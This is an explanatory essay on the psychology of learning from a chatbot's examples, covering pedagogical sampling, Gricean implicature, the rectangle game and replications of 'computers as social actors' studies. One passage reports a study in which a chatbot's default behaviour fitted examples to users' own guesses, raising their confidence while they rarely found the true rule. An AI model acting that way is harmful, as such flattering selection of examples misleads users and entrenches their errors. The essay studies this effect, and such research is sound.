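# Do people treat a chatbot's answers as if a helpful teacher had chosen them?

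## What it means to read an answer as a teacher's choice

Learning from examples depends on a guess about how somebody chose them, which psychologists call a sampling assumption. People usually assume that another person chose examples to be helpful. When a parent points to a robin and says "bird", listeners learn from the parent's reason for choosing the robin as well as from the robin itself. Adults now get many of their examples, lists and explanations from chatbots and AI assistants. Whether they make the same assumption about a machine is a question about human psychology, separate from whether the assumption is justified.

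Suppose a user has a basket of four red and eight brown mushrooms and has heard of a warning that applies to at least some of them. The user asks an assistant for an example of a mushroom the warning covers, and the assistant names a red one. The answer is true, but it would be true whether the warning covered only the red mushrooms or the whole basket. The user can also reason from the fact that the assistant chose a red mushroom when there were twice as many brown ones.

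### Weak, strong and pedagogical sampling

How much a choice reveals depends on how it was made. In *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014) distinguish three ways of choosing an item. In weak sampling, someone picks an item without regard to the category and then labels it as inside or outside, as when they draw a mushroom blindfolded and then look it up. In strong sampling, someone draws at random from inside the category, so only mushrooms in the category can turn up. In pedagogical sampling, someone who knows the category picks an item to help the learner infer the category, and so passes over examples that are true but not much help.

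A learner makes the pedagogical assumption when they believe that pedagogical sampling produced what they see. In *Pedagogical learning*, Ouyang and Frank (2017) define the title phrase the same way, as learning by someone who believes the evidence comes from a helpful teacher.

Under weak sampling, an example rules out the categories it contradicts and doesn't change the relative plausibility of the rest. Strong sampling also favors smaller categories, because a given member is more likely to be drawn from a category of four than from one of twelve. This preference grows with more examples. People who hear a new word applied to three similar things generalize it less widely than people who hear it applied to one, as if they took the lack of more varied examples as evidence for a narrower meaning.

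People consider how examples were chosen when they learn from them. The textbook chapter *Sampling assumptions* gives a simplified account of an experiment by Fei Xu and Josh Tenenbaum. In one condition, a teacher picked three blue circles from a pile and called them "wugs". In the other, the teacher picked one blue circle, a child who presumably did not know the word picked two more, and the teacher confirmed that these were wugs too. Learners in both conditions saw the same three objects with the same labels, but they were much more likely to restrict the word to blue circles when the teacher had picked all three. The difference must have come from what they believed about the picking, since nothing else differed. However, this does not show that they thought the teacher wanted to help, because even a teacher picking at random from among the wugs would have given them some reason to narrow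 the word's meaning.

### The model of teacher and learner

To pull those two possibilities apart, Shafto and colleagues wrote down what a fully rational learner would conclude from a teacher's example. Let h stand for a hypothesis about the category and x for the example. Write L(h | x) for the learner's belief in h after seeing x, T(x | h) for the probability that a teacher who has h in mind picks x, and P(h) for the learner's belief in h beforehand, the prior. Bayes' theorem then gives

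L(h | x) = T(x | h) × P(h) ÷ Σ T(x | h′) × P(h′)

where the sum runs over every hypothesis that the learner is considering. More briefly, belief in h is proportional to the chance of seeing x if h is true, times the prior. The sampling assumption enters through T and nowhere else. Put a random draw there and the formula describes ordinary learning from data. For a teacher, the model has

T(x | h) ∝ L(h | x)^α

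so the teacher picks an example in proportion to the belief in the truth that it would produce, raised to the power α. The exponent measures how hard the teacher tries. At α = 0 every example consistent with h is equally likely, at α = 1 the teacher favours examples in direct proportion to how convincing they are, and as α grows the teacher settles on the best one available. Shafto and colleagues kept α at 1 throughout. Alister, Ransom and Perfors (2023), in *Inferring the truth from deception*, also let it fall below 0, which describes an informant who cannot lie but picks true examples that steer the learner away from the truth. They tested people against such informants there and again in *When a helpful bias is unhelpful* (2026).

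The two formulas refer to each other: the teacher's choice depends on what the learner will believe, and that belief depends on what the learner thinks the teacher would choose. One way to solve them is to start with a learner who expects random examples, work out how a teacher would choose for that learner, then what a learner who knows this would believe, and repeat until the numbers stop changing. Shafto and colleagues offer this as a description of where good reasoning ends up. They don't claim that people run this loop in their heads, and they allow that some simpler mental process may reach the same result.

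### The mushrooms worked through

In the basket example, the narrow rule covers the 4 red mushrooms and the broad rule covers all 12. The user starts out thinking the two rules are equally likely, so the priors cancel. The user's belief in the narrow rule is then the chance of seeing this red mushroom under that rule, divided by the sum of the chances of seeing it under each rule.

Under weak sampling, a blind draw from the basket picks this particular mushroom with probability 1/12 whichever rule is true, and the label "covered" is correct under both rules. Belief in the narrow rule therefore stays at 1/12 ÷ (1/12 + 1/12) = 0.5.

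Under strong sampling, the draw comes only from the mushrooms the rule covers. This mushroom has a 1/4 chance of being drawn if the rule is narrow and a 1/12 chance if it is broad. Belief in the narrow rule is therefore 1/4 ÷ (1/4 + 1/12), which is 3/12 ÷ 4/12 = 0.75.

In one round of pedagogical reasoning with α = 1, the teacher imagines a strong-sampling learner. On seeing a red mushroom, that learner would give the narrow rule a probability of 0.75 and the broad rule 0.25. On seeing a brown one, the learner would be certain of the broad rule. A teacher with the narrow rule in mind has four red mushrooms to choose from and picks each with probability 1/4. A teacher with the broad rule in mind gives each of the four red mushrooms a weight of 0.25 and each of the eight brown ones a weight of 1. The weights add up to 4 × 0.25 + 8 × 1 = 9, so this teacher picks any given red mushroom with probability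 0.25 ÷ 9 = 1/36. The real learner, who sees a red mushroom and knows how the teacher chooses, therefore gives the narrow rule a probability of 1/4 ÷ (1/4 + 1/36) = 0.9.

| What the user assumes about the picking | Chance of this red mushroom under the narrow rule | Chance under the broad rule | Belief in the narrow rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak sampling | 1/12 | 1/12 | 0.5 |
| Misleading informant, α = −1 | 1/4 | 1/6 | 0.6 |
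| Strong sampling | 1/4 | 1/12 | 0.75 |
| Pedagogical sampling, α = 1, one round | 1/4 | 1/36 | 0.9 |

Belief in the narrow rule rises from 0.75 to 0.9 only because nobody mentioned the brown mushrooms. A teacher who meant the whole basket would have shown a brown one eight times out of nine. Repeating the same reasoning raises the belief to about 0.95, and further rounds push it towards certainty.

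In the row for the misleading informant, the informant believes the user is a trusting learner who assumes strong sampling, and the user knows this. An informant hiding a broad rule would want to show a red mushroom, so a red mushroom is weaker evidence for the narrow rule than one drawn at random. Alister and colleagues equate α = 0 with weak sampling, which is right for games where the informant may also show items from outside the category. Here the informant can show only mushrooms that the rule covers, so α = 0 gives the strong-sampling figure of 0.75.

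If an assistant drew at random from the covered mushrooms, a user who makes the pedagogical assumption will therefore be surer than they should be, at 0.9 instead of 0.75. When the assumption is correct, though, it can help a lot. Ouyang and Frank asked people to write examples that would teach a friend a rule about strings of characters, such as "exactly five digits", then gave the examples to two computer learners. One treated them as weakly sampled and the other as a teacher's. In the most favourable settings, the learner that assumed a teacher gave the right rule a probability of about 0.8, against 0.25 for the other, and at its worst it did equally well. They also conjectured that a mislabelled example might do more harm to a learner who expects help.

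Even a helpful and well-informed teacher can fail if the learner has other possibilities in mind. The chapter *Sampling assumptions* describes a study by Rosie Aboody and colleagues in which 20 people chose examples to teach a rule to 200 others, and only about half of the learners fully learned it. The researchers then ran the pedagogical model on the teachers' examples. With 55 candidate rules or fewer, the model recovered the right rule from 75% of the sets of examples; with 95 candidates, it managed 55%. The researchers concluded that the learners had probably been considering more rules, and more complicated ones, than the teachers had thought to exclude. Likewise, the red mushroom is a good example for a user who is wondering about colour, but useless to one who suspects that the warning is about size.

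### How far, how complete, how typical

The mushroom problem is about how broadly a rule applies. Chatbot users draw at least two other conclusions from examples and lists, and the pedagogical assumption supports some more strongly than others.

A person who asks for a medicine's side effects, gets four, and concludes that no others are worth knowing about has made a completeness inference. They infer that anything the answer leaves out does not exist, does not apply or does not matter. The pedagogical assumption supports this inference well if the informant knows the subject and what the learner needs. The reasoning is the same as with the brown mushrooms, with the omission as evidence. Even preschool children explore less after a demonstration by a teacher who knows what there is to show. Under weak sampling, the same omission would be almost no evidence that there is nothing else worth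 knowing.

Someone who asks for an example of a small business and reads about a bakery might conclude that bakeries are common. This is a typicality inference, from the example to what is frequent in the world. It rests on the assumption that the example was drawn at random, since common things then turn up more often than rare ones. This differs from trusting a teacher, who doesn't have to choose examples in proportion to how common they are.

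An experiment by Shafto and colleagues shows how far human teachers' choices depart from random draws. They gave 28 students a set of 27 cards showing "widgets", each with a line on it. The lines ran from 8 to 22 millimetres and clustered around 14.5. Each student picked three cards to teach somebody how long the lines on widgets tend to be. Random draws would mostly have produced three medium-length lines, but nearly half the students chose one short, one medium and one long, marking the centre of the range and its two ends.

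Another 84 people each saw three cards and rated how likely various new lines were to be widgets. The researchers told some that an earlier participant had chosen the cards to teach with, and others that the cards were random samples. They varied this cover story independently of how the cards had actually been chosen. People generalized less widely when they believed a teacher had chosen the cards. Those who saw a teacher's cards but believed them random generalized most widely, as one would expect if they mistook a deliberately spread-out set for a random sample. Strong sampling cannot explain the effect of the cover story, since the cards came from inside the category either way.

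The teachers in Ouyang and Frank's study chose less typical examples. To convey "exactly five digits", they tended to pair a string that fits, such as 12345, with one that just misses, such as 1234 or 1234A. Hardly any of the strings that break the rule come that close to following it. The near miss is a good example because it shows where the category ends, but anyone who took it as typical would get the wrong idea of what most rule-breaking strings look like.

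Inferring how common something is from examples therefore fits with assuming that the examples were sampled at random. Someone who does this with a chatbot's answers is treating them more as a random sample of the world than as a teacher's choices. The distinction is not perfectly sharp, because a teacher who wants to show what is usual will choose a usual example, like the middling card in the widget experiment. Alister and colleagues also remark that a helpful informant would consider a robin a better example of a bird than an emu. But a good example of a bird is not necessarily a common bird, so experimenters have to ask specifically about how good an example is or how common it is, depending on which they want to measure.

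### The conversational counterpart

Philosophers of language had described an assumption similar to the pedagogical one decades earlier. In *Logic and Conversation*, Grice (1975) proposed that people in a conversation expect each other to follow a cooperative principle, which is to contribute what the shared purpose of the conversation calls for at that point. Under this principle are more specific maxims: speakers should give as much information as the exchange needs and no more, say only what they believe and have evidence for, be relevant, and be clear. Because listeners expect speakers to follow these maxims, they work out implicatures, which are things a speaker conveys without saying them.

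In one of Grice's examples, a driver standing by a stopped car says that they are out of petrol, and a passer-by replies that there is a garage round the corner. The passer-by doesn't say that the garage is open, but the driver takes that as part of the message, because the remark would be irrelevant unless the passer-by thought the garage was open, or at least might be. Grice gave three conditions for an implicature of this kind: the listener can presume that the speaker is cooperating; what the speaker said is consistent with cooperating only if the speaker also thinks some further thing; and the speaker thinks that the listener can work this out.

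Two more of his cases bear on lists and omissions. In one, a tutor writes a reference for a student who wants a philosophy job, and mentions only the student's excellent English and regular attendance. The reader concludes that the student is no good at philosophy, because the reader assumes that a tutor knows how a student does at the subject. In the other, someone planning a trip through France asks where a friend lives and is told "Somewhere in the South of France". The listener concludes only that the speaker doesn't know the town. Similarly, to infer that a chatbot's answer is complete, a user has to suppose that the system had any missing item available and would have included it if it mattered.

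Grice thought these expectations applied to cooperation in general, including outside conversation. If someone mending a car needs four screws, a helper should hand over four, not two or six. Because an implicature rests on the presumption that speakers are cooperating, they can cancel it by making plain that they are not cooperating in the usual way. A notice on a chatbot's output would have to do roughly the same.

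Pedagogical sampling and Gricean cooperation both let a listener learn from the reason behind a choice, but they are not quite the same. Shafto and colleagues point out that teaching aims at some objective truth, usually a general one, while conversation can have many aims, including mere agreement. An assistant recommending a restaurant, for example, may seem cooperative without seeming to teach anything.

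Grice's account raises a philosophical problem when applied to a machine, and experiments on users cannot settle it. According to *Can AI and humans genuinely communicate?* (2024), genuine communication requires overt intentions for the other party to recognize. If chatbots have no such intentions, then strictly speaking their answers implicate nothing. Users could still draw inferences from those answers, because the inferences depend on the listener presuming that the speaker is cooperating, even if that presumption is false.

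### What would count as evidence

People can expect good answers from a chatbot without assuming that a helpful teacher chose them. *Human-AI Interactions Through A Gricean Lens* (2021), a study from before the current generation of chatbots, sorted people's interactions with AI by Grice's four kinds of maxim and concluded that users apply the maxims to AI, sometimes commenting on its performance in those terms. This is evidence that people judge the output by a standard. A user who complains that an answer was irrelevant expected a relevant one, but the complaint doesn't show whether that user would read anything into what a relevant answer leaves out.

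The most direct test is a framing experiment, which shows everyone the same example and varies what they are told about where it came from or how it was chosen. One group would be told that an AI assistant picked the red mushroom to help them work out the rule, a second that the assistant drew it at random from the covered ones, and a third that a human teacher picked it. A fourth group would be told only that the example came from an AI assistant. If the first group believes the narrow rule more than the second does, people can apply the pedagogical assumption to a machine. If the fourth group answers like the first, people apply it without prompting, which is the case that matters for everyday use.

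The material must also be chosen carefully, because pedagogical and strong sampling often lead learners to similar conclusions, as Shafto and colleagues concede. A narrow generalization is therefore weak evidence that learners believe a helpful teacher chose the examples. People can also draw conclusions from omissions without assuming that anyone meant to help, as when they infer from a complete railway timetable that there is no train at noon. An experimenter would have to show that the inference weakens when an equally well-informed source is not trying to help.

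People also have expectations about what teachers find worth teaching, and these can have the opposite effect. Shafto, Goodman and colleagues (2010), in *Prior expectations in pedagogical situations*, measured these expectations separately. Their 24 students read about pairs of people who were either "teaching" or "talking" about an enzyme, and saw a full list of which of eight animals had it, so there was no choice of examples to reason about. On a scale from −10 to 10, students leaned towards the person with the more general fact when the pair were teaching (0.66 on average) and towards the one with the more specific fact when they were talking (−0.56). The leanings were slight and the group was small. Still, if people expect general lessons from a teacher-like chatbot, that expectation would widen their conclusions while the pedagogical assumption narrowed them. The two effects could cancel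 out, so an experiment might find no difference between its groups even if both were present.

In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) considered a user who states a guess, receives examples that the system has fitted to it, and treats them as draws from the world. They proved that such users, taken together, get no closer to the truth, while each one grows surer of their initial guess. They then asked 557 people to discover a rule about sets of three numbers, starting from 2-4-6, with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.1. The rule was that all three numbers are even. Of those who received random even numbers, 29.5% found it, compared with 5.9% of those who worked with the chatbot in its default state. Confidence fell by an average of 56.8 points out of 100 with the random numbers and rose by 5.4 with the default chatbot. The study lacks a crucial measurement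 of whether participants treated the chatbot's examples as draws from the world.

This is good evidence that a chatbot's choice of examples can mislead people. It doesn't show what people assumed about how the examples were chosen, because Batista and Griffiths measured only discovery and confidence, and the groups saw different numbers but weren't told different things about where the numbers came from. The users in the mathematical model treat the examples as random draws. But a user who thought of the chatbot as a teacher would have ended up at least as confident. After guessing "numbers going up by two", this user would expect a helpful teacher to answer a wrong guess with a counterexample, and so would take 8-10-12 as confirmation.

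## The rectangle game: helpful, random and misleading informants

In the rectangle game, a learner tries to find the size and position of a rectangle hidden on a grid. An informant who knows the answer reveals points one at a time, marking each as inside or outside the rectangle, and the learner draws a guess. The points are examples and the rectangle is the category, so the size of the drawing shows how far the learner generalizes. Psychologists have used the game to test whether people draw different conclusions when the informant is helpful, picks points at random or wants them to fail. None of these experiments involved an AI, but in one condition the researchers told people that a computer had generated the points.

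### What each informant should lead a learner to guess

Suppose the grid has ten rows and ten columns, and the learner sees two points inside the rectangle, at column 4, row 4 and at column 6, row 6. The smallest rectangle that contains both points covers 9 cells. There are 400 rectangles that contain both, and they cover about 42 cells on average.

In weak sampling, a computer picks the points at random from the whole grid and somebody then labels them. Points chosen this way rule out every rectangle that misses one of them, but they don't favour any of the remaining 400. If all rectangles were equally likely to begin with, the 9-cell one now has a probability of 1 in 400. A helpful informant with a large rectangle in mind, however, would have marked its far corners, so a learner who makes the pedagogical assumption should draw the 9-cell rectangle or something close to it.

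An informant who wants the learner to fail, but cannot lie, must consider how much the learner trusts them. A trusting learner will draw tightly around the points, so the informant can bunch them together inside a much larger rectangle. A learner who expects this should draw a large rectangle. If the informant expects suspicion, bunching the points no longer works, and the informant should instead choose points that reveal as little as possible. Those points may lie nearer the true edges, so the pedagogical model predicts a mixture of small and large guesses, with more large ones than small.

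When people know that the informant is a teacher, they behave much as the model predicts. In the original version of the game, Shafto and colleagues asked 18 students to teach rectangles by choosing points. The students strongly preferred corners for points inside the rectangle and put nearly all the outside points close to its edge. Students who believed that a teacher had chosen two inside points for them drew rectangles with those points near the corners. A comparison group of 29 picked two places on the board themselves and asked whether each was inside, and their rectangles showed no such pattern. Shafto and colleagues concluded that people don't simply prefer to draw rectangles tightly around points. But the two groups had different points to work with, so they differed in their evidence as well as in what they could assume about it.

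### Four informants with the same clues

In *To catch a liar* (Montague, Navarro and colleagues, 2011), people played the game with deceptive informants, but there too the clues varied with the informant. Alister and colleagues (2023) removed this problem by showing everybody the same clues in some rounds, whichever informant they had. They recruited 798 people online, and each played eight rounds on a 10×10 grid, with four clues per round and a new guess after every clue. The shared clues appeared in the second and eighth rounds. The other six rounds used clues typical of the informant, to give people some experience of how the informant behaved.

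Half the participants read a cover story about the informant, a student called Ellie from the research group. There were four versions:

- Ellie was on the participant's team and would earn more the closer the guess came to the true rectangle (helpful).
- A computer generated the points at random, and Ellie labelled them as inside or outside (random).
- Ellie was not on the team, could not lie, would earn more the further the guess was from the truth, and thought the participant didn't know this (misleading).
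- Ellie had the same aims, but knew that the participant was aware of them (uninformative).

The other half read nothing about the informant and had only the clues to go on.

In this first experiment, people in every group drew rectangles that fitted closely around the inside points. Those with the helpful informant drew slightly smaller ones, but the model had predicted a much larger difference. Alister and colleagues also worked out which value of α, the model's measure of how hard the informant is trying to help, best explained each drawing. Participants in every group mostly drew as if they assumed the informant was helpful. The result for the uninformative group is hard to interpret, because the model sometimes predicts tight rectangles for that group too.

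The participants had not simply ignored the cover stories. They had to pass a quiz before playing, and at the end most of those given a story correctly said what kind of informant they had. The researchers found the same pattern of drawings when they looked only at people who answered correctly, so people could say that the clues were random and still draw as if a teacher had placed them.

People may also have known that the informant wasn't helping but not known what to do about it. To test this, Alister and colleagues repeated the experiment with 804 new participants and showed them the true rectangle after every odd-numbered round, so each person had seen four answers by the final round. People with the helpful informant now drew even tighter rectangles, while those in the other groups drew wider ones than before. These differences appeared even without a cover story.

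The groups with misleading and uninformative informants still didn't favour large rectangles, even though that is the best strategy under the model. Their drawings looked like those of learners who think the clues are random, with estimates of α centred on zero. They had learned that the tightest rectangle was usually wrong, but not how the informant was steering them.

The final question, on how the informant had chosen the clues, gives a separate measure of what people believed. These are the percentages who identified their informant correctly:

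| What participants received | Helpful informant | Random informant | Misleading informant | Uninformative informant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story, no feedback | 82 | 64 | 83 | 89 |
| Story and feedback | 94 | 51 | 81 | 82 |
| Neither | 46 | 30 | 5 | 47 |
| Feedback, no story | 76 | 30 | 3 | 47 |

Participants chose among four answers, so guessing would be right 25% of the time for the helpful and random informants. For the other two, the researchers accepted either "misleading" or "uninformative", so guessing would be right 50% of the time. Without a story, 30% of participants recognized random clues, which is hardly distinguishable from guessing with roughly 100 people in each group. Feedback did not change that figure, although it raised recognition of the helpful informant from 46% to 76%.

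Alister and colleagues took the better recognition of helpful clues as a sign that people strongly expect an informant to help. The 46% who said "helpful" without seeing the answers are better evidence for this than the 76% who said it after seeing them. People who have seen the answers can notice that the points keep landing on the corners, which is a more distinctive pattern than random points make. Those who hadn't seen the answers had little to judge by. The figures for the misleading informant also support this expectation. Among people who had a misleading informant and had not read a story, about 95% called the clues helpful or random. Alister and colleagues' statement that participants could tell when an informant was not being helpful holds mainly for those who had read a story.

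### Points from a computer

Of the conditions in these experiments, the random one is closest to a machine picking examples at random. People knew from the story that a computer had generated the points and Ellie had only labelled them, so they could not infer from the points' positions what anybody wanted them to learn. They still drew tight rectangles in the experiment without feedback. With feedback they drew larger ones, but still somewhat preferred small rectangles, although the model predicted no such preference.

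Some people in the random group seem not to have accepted the story that their clues were random. When asked at the end how the clues had come about, 36% of those without feedback and 49% of those with it gave an answer other than "random", though all had answered questions about the story before playing. The design may have encouraged this. To keep the clues identical across groups, the researchers gave the random group a last round with three points inside the rectangle and one outside before asking the question. If a rectangle covers a quarter of the grid, four random points will fall that way only about 5% of the time.

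Even so, the result counts against the idea that people stop reading purpose into examples as soon as they hear that a computer produced them. But Ellie was involved in every clue, so participants may have given her some of the credit. An AI assistant also differs greatly from a random number generator. It replies in sentences to what the user has asked, which might make its examples seem more deliberate. Only a framing experiment with an AI as the source could show whether it does.

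In the widget experiment, Shafto and colleagues found that telling people the examples were random did make them generalize more widely. But widget participants rated how likely each new line was to belong, so they could express uncertainty by giving middling ratings to many lines, while players in the rectangle game had to choose a single rectangle.

This matters a good deal for the random condition. In the example with 400 possible rectangles, the 9-cell one is no less likely than any other. Someone who draws it because it is the most obvious choice may have made no assumption about the informant. It would usually be a poor choice for getting close to the answer, since the average rectangle is more than four times as large, but people may not have considered this.

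### Why misleading informants are hard to learn from

A learner who distrusts the informant still has to work out where the rectangle is. To do this, the learner has to imagine where the informant would have put the points for each possible rectangle, given what the informant believes about the learner, and then infer the rectangle from the points actually shown. A 10×10 grid has 3,025 possible rectangles. Many participants outside the helpful groups wrote afterwards that they hadn't known how to interpret the clues and had just guessed.

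With fewer possibilities, people do much better. Warner, Stoess and Shafto (2011), in *Reasoning in teaching and misleading situations*, had pairs of students play a game with three windows in a row. Behind the windows was one of six boats: one large boat that filled all three windows, two medium boats that each filled two neighbouring windows, and three small boats that each filled one. The informant hid one window, and the learner bet on whether boat or water was behind it.

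Suppose the learner sees boat in the left and middle windows. The boat could be large, with its right end hidden, or medium, with water on the right. Teachers with a large boat showed both its ends 98% of the time, so if the informant is a teacher, the hidden window almost certainly contains water. Misleaders with a large boat hid one of its ends 99% of the time, so if they favoured neither end, they produced this view about half the time. Informants with a medium boat hid each of the three windows about equally often, so they produced this view about a third of the time. If the informant is a misleader, the chance that the boat is large is therefore 1/2 ÷ (1/2 + 1/3), or 60%.

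The students' bets moved in the right direction, correlating with the model's predictions at 0.98 with teachers and 0.93 with misleaders across all the views a learner could get. They were right 87% of the time with teachers and only 51% with misleaders, but a competent misleader reveals little. Warner and colleagues then ran a version in which learners knew nothing about the informant's aims. On a scale from −10 for extremely deceptive to 10 for extremely helpful, these learners rated teachers 3.94 on average and misleaders −2.47. This result comes from only 31 of the 46 pairs, because the researchers removed the rest, mostly for seeming to misunderstand the game.

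The boat game suggests that people with misleading informants in the rectangle game could believe that somebody would mislead them, but mostly ran into a limit on how much they could work out.

Misleading others seems to come more easily. Ransom, Voorspoels and colleagues (2017), in *A cognitive analysis of deception without lying*, asked people to play a pirate who must give an explorer a true hint about a treasure map. The 76 players analysed chose misleading hints far more often when the explorer thought they were teammates than when the explorer thought they were opponents. Even preschoolers can pick evidence to deceive. In *Controlling the message*, 18 of the 32 children given this task picked the set of blocks best suited to deceiving.

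In 2023, Alister and colleagues wondered whether learners would do better after a turn as the informant, with the misleading strategy fresh in their minds. If not, they reasoned, the difficulty must come from something other than a failure to imagine the informant's position. Alister, Ransom and Perfors (2024) reported in *Practicing deception does not make you better at handling it* that learners still struggled after practising deception.

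### The helpful bias and what else might explain it

In the 2026 journal version of this work, Alister and colleagues call the overall pattern a helpful bias. In their task, people assumed that the informant meant to help unless they received explicit feedback, and even with feedback they adjusted less than they should have according to the model. The journal version includes a third experiment in which some participants had been informants themselves. This experience made the bias harder to overcome when the clues were random.

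A 2014 experiment had a similar result. When learners saw one point inside the rectangle and one outside, those who had already taken a turn as teacher tended to guess a rectangle with the inside point in a corner, as the model predicts. Those who had not taught did the opposite, even though they also believed that a teacher had chosen the points. Perhaps choosing clues for a purpose makes people readier to see a purpose in the clues they receive. If so, whether people treat clues as helpful depends partly on what they have just been doing, and not only on what they generally believe about informants.

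The term "helpful bias" also covers two findings that can occur separately. First, people without a cover story tend to describe clues as helpful, which is direct evidence of a pedagogical assumption. Second, people draw tight rectangles, including many who said that the clues were random or that the informant was against them. The drawings are therefore not straightforward evidence of what people believed about the informant.

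Alister and colleagues offer another possible explanation for the drawings. Their model treats every rectangle as equally likely before the first clue, but people may have expected small or medium rectangles from the start. With only four clues, a shared expectation would make all the groups' drawings more similar in size. People in the random group would then draw tight rectangles even if they didn't assume the clues were meant to help. They suggest measuring this expectation directly by asking people to guess before they see any clues.

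This objection is strong against the experiment without feedback, where the main finding is that all the groups looked alike. It is weaker against the experiment with feedback, where the helpful group drew smaller rectangles than before and the others drew larger ones. The rounds that gave people experience of their informant differed between groups only in the clues, so anything people learned about the usual size of the rectangles should have moved all the groups in the same direction. They must have learned something about how the clues related to the rectangle. But they could have done so without considering the informant's intentions. A person can notice that the rectangle keeps turning out bigger than the clues suggest and draw bigger ones from then on.

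The comparison group from 2014 also makes it less likely that people always draw tight rectangles. Those students picked their own points and did not draw rectangles with the points in the corners. People may assume that points were chosen to help them when the points come from elsewhere, even from a computer, but not when they choose the points themselves. No one has tested this using the same points in both situations.

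### When people do suspect the selection

Alister and colleagues acknowledge that people may expect unhelpful sources in other settings. They cite their earlier study of social media, *Source independence affects argument persuasiveness when the relevance is clear* (Alister, Ransom and Perfors, 2022). Participants rated a claim before and after reading four posts that all supported it or all opposed it. In some cases each post shared a different source, and in others all four shared the same one. Four independent sources are better evidence than one source repeated four times, but in two experiments with 111 and 109 people, the number of sources made no difference to how far participants changed their minds. It made a small difference in a third experiment, where the posters said they had formed their opinion after reading the source, though the effect seemed to be reversed for posts that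 opposed the claim.

Alister and colleagues think people ignore the source unless the poster has clearly relied on it, because they know how often others share articles without reading them properly. If that is right, people do not assume posters choose their evidence carefully. But the study never asked participants how they thought posters chose what to share, and someone who paid no attention to the sources would have given the same answers.

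Perfors, Navarro and Shafto (2018), in *Stronger evidence isn't always better*, provide better evidence, because they asked readers about the person who had selected what they saw. In their study, 571 readers saw an article in which a journalist quoted two or three people, either potential voters talking about a candidate or scientists talking about climate change. In one version everybody quoted was at least 90% confident, and in the other, one person strongly disagreed. Readers most often called the journalist impartial when the article included the dissenter and biased when it did not. Readers knew nothing else about the journalist, so they must have based their answers on the article and on what they already thought about journalists and the topic.

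These readers had help that players of the rectangle game lacked. They knew that journalists choose whom to quote, and one-sided quotation is a familiar sign of bias. The question also raised the possibility of bias. People who don't know what a slanted selection would look like, such as players of the rectangle game without a cover story, are much less likely to spot one.

In a familiar setting, people can also discount a choice that nobody intended. Colantonio, Durkin and colleagues (2021), in *The Intentional Selection Assumption*, offered people a newspaper subscription that was online only, print only, or both. They told one group that the print-only offer was on the website by accident but could still be bought. In their second experiment, 18 of the 30 people who chose between the online and joint subscriptions took the joint one when the seller had meant to offer all three, compared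 with only 8 of 31 when the print-only offer was a mistake. People also rated access to print as more important to them when the print-only offer was intentional, as if they had inferred something about its value from the seller's decision to offer it. The groups were small, and the same comparison had been only marginal in the first experiment. Still, a single sentence about an accident seems to have changed what people inferred from the same options, whereas the story about a computer had much less effect in the rectangle game.

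## Social responses to computers, from the 1990s to chatbots

In the rectangle game, many people drew as if somebody had placed the points to help them, even after hearing that a computer had generated the points. A hypothesis called "computers as social actors" would explain this. In the 1990s, Clifford Nass, a communication researcher at Stanford University, and his colleagues proposed that people apply the social rules they use with one another to computers without thinking. If this holds for chatbots, people might treat a chatbot as a teacher out of habit, regardless of what they know about how it works.

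### The politeness experiment

The best-known evidence concerns politeness. People usually rate a lesson more kindly when the teacher asks for their opinion than when someone else does. Nass, Steuer and Tauber (1994) tested whether people are as polite to a computer. Heyselaar (2023) rebuilt the experiment from the scripts in *Are People Polite to Computers?* by Nass, Moon and Carney (1999), a fuller write-up. Heyselaar's paper, *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, describes each step.

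Each participant took a lesson about American culture on a plain desktop computer. The experimenter said that the computer would choose 20 facts out of 1,000 to complement what the participant already knew, and that the more familiar they were with a fact, the fewer others they would get on that topic. After each fact, such as the percentage of American teenagers who kiss on a first date, participants rated how much they knew about it. Everyone actually saw the same 20 facts in the same order. They then took a test of 12 multiple-choice questions, and the program told them all that they had answered the same eight correctly. It also displayed praise for its own teaching, so that a positive evaluation would clearly be the polite response.

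Finally, participants rated the lesson and the scoring on 21 adjectives, such as "helpful", "fair" and "warm". One group typed their ratings on the computer that had taught them, another on an identical computer in a different room, and a third used pencil and paper. The researchers had made the machine as impersonal as they could. It had no face or voice, and its messages used "this computer" instead of "I".

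Heyselaar reports that in the 1994 study, people who evaluated a computer on that same computer rated it 5.6 out of 10 on average, while those who answered on a different computer rated it 4.5. There were only ten people in each group, but the difference was very large, at about 1.6 standard deviations. Ratings given on the same computer also varied less from person to person, which the researchers interpreted as a sign of white lies, since honest opinions tend to differ more. Nass, Moon and Carney found the same pattern in two studies of 30 people, one with text and one with a voice. People who answered on paper were also less positive than those who answered on the same computer. Consideration for the programmer would not explain the result, because participants had no reason to think the second computer had a different programmer.

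People in these experiments denied that they were being polite to a computer. In 2000, Nass and Youngme Moon explained this mismatch between what people said and what they did as mindlessness. They argued that a few cues, such as using language, responding to the user and doing a job that people normally do, trigger familiar social habits, which people follow without considering whether they suit a machine. Their other examples included people who returned favours to computers or applied gender stereotypes to them. In one experiment, viewers thought better of the same programmes when they watched them on a "specialist" television set than on a "generalist" one, although a television set doesn't choose or make what it shows.

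Nass and Byron Reeves also argued that the human brain never evolved a separate response to machines that behave socially, because for most of human history only living creatures, mostly other people, behaved that way. They therefore expected experience with computers to make no difference to how people respond.

If people mindlessly treat a chatbot's examples as a teacher's choices, purely out of habit, a notice explaining how the system produced the examples should have little effect on what they infer, but if they do so because of their beliefs about the system, a notice that changes those beliefs should change the inference too.

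### Attempts to repeat the effect

Heyselaar repeated the experiment in 2022 with 132 people at Radboud University in the Netherlands, leaving out the paper questionnaire. This time both groups gave an average rating of 5.7, with the same spread. With that many participants, the study rules out an effect close to the size of the original, but it could have missed a difference of up to about a third of a standard deviation.

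Heyselaar concluded that people no longer treat desktop computers as social actors, and suggested that people do so only with technology that is still new. In the early 1990s, even people who used computers daily had mostly used them for word processing and email, so a computer that taught and praised them was new to them. On this view, people respond socially to chatbots for now but will stop as they get used to them.

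The evidence for the novelty explanation is weak. The experiment tested an old device and compared the results with those from three decades earlier, but it didn't test a new device. Heyselaar also points to looser replications, in which people responded socially to smartphones and to Amazon's voice assistant Alexa, but not to a text-based chatbot in 2003 or to robots in 2021. For novelty to explain the 2003 result, chatbots would already have to have been familiar technology, which seems unlikely.

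Another possibility Heyselaar raises is that people now assume computers are connected. Someone who thought the first computer could access what they typed on the second might have been polite in both rooms. The averages are compatible with this, since both groups in 2022 were as positive as the polite group in the original study. But the 2022 participants may also have liked the lesson more than Stanford students did in the 1990s. The paper questionnaire might have helped to decide between these explanations, but Heyselaar dropped it because people may answer differently on paper for reasons unrelated to politeness.

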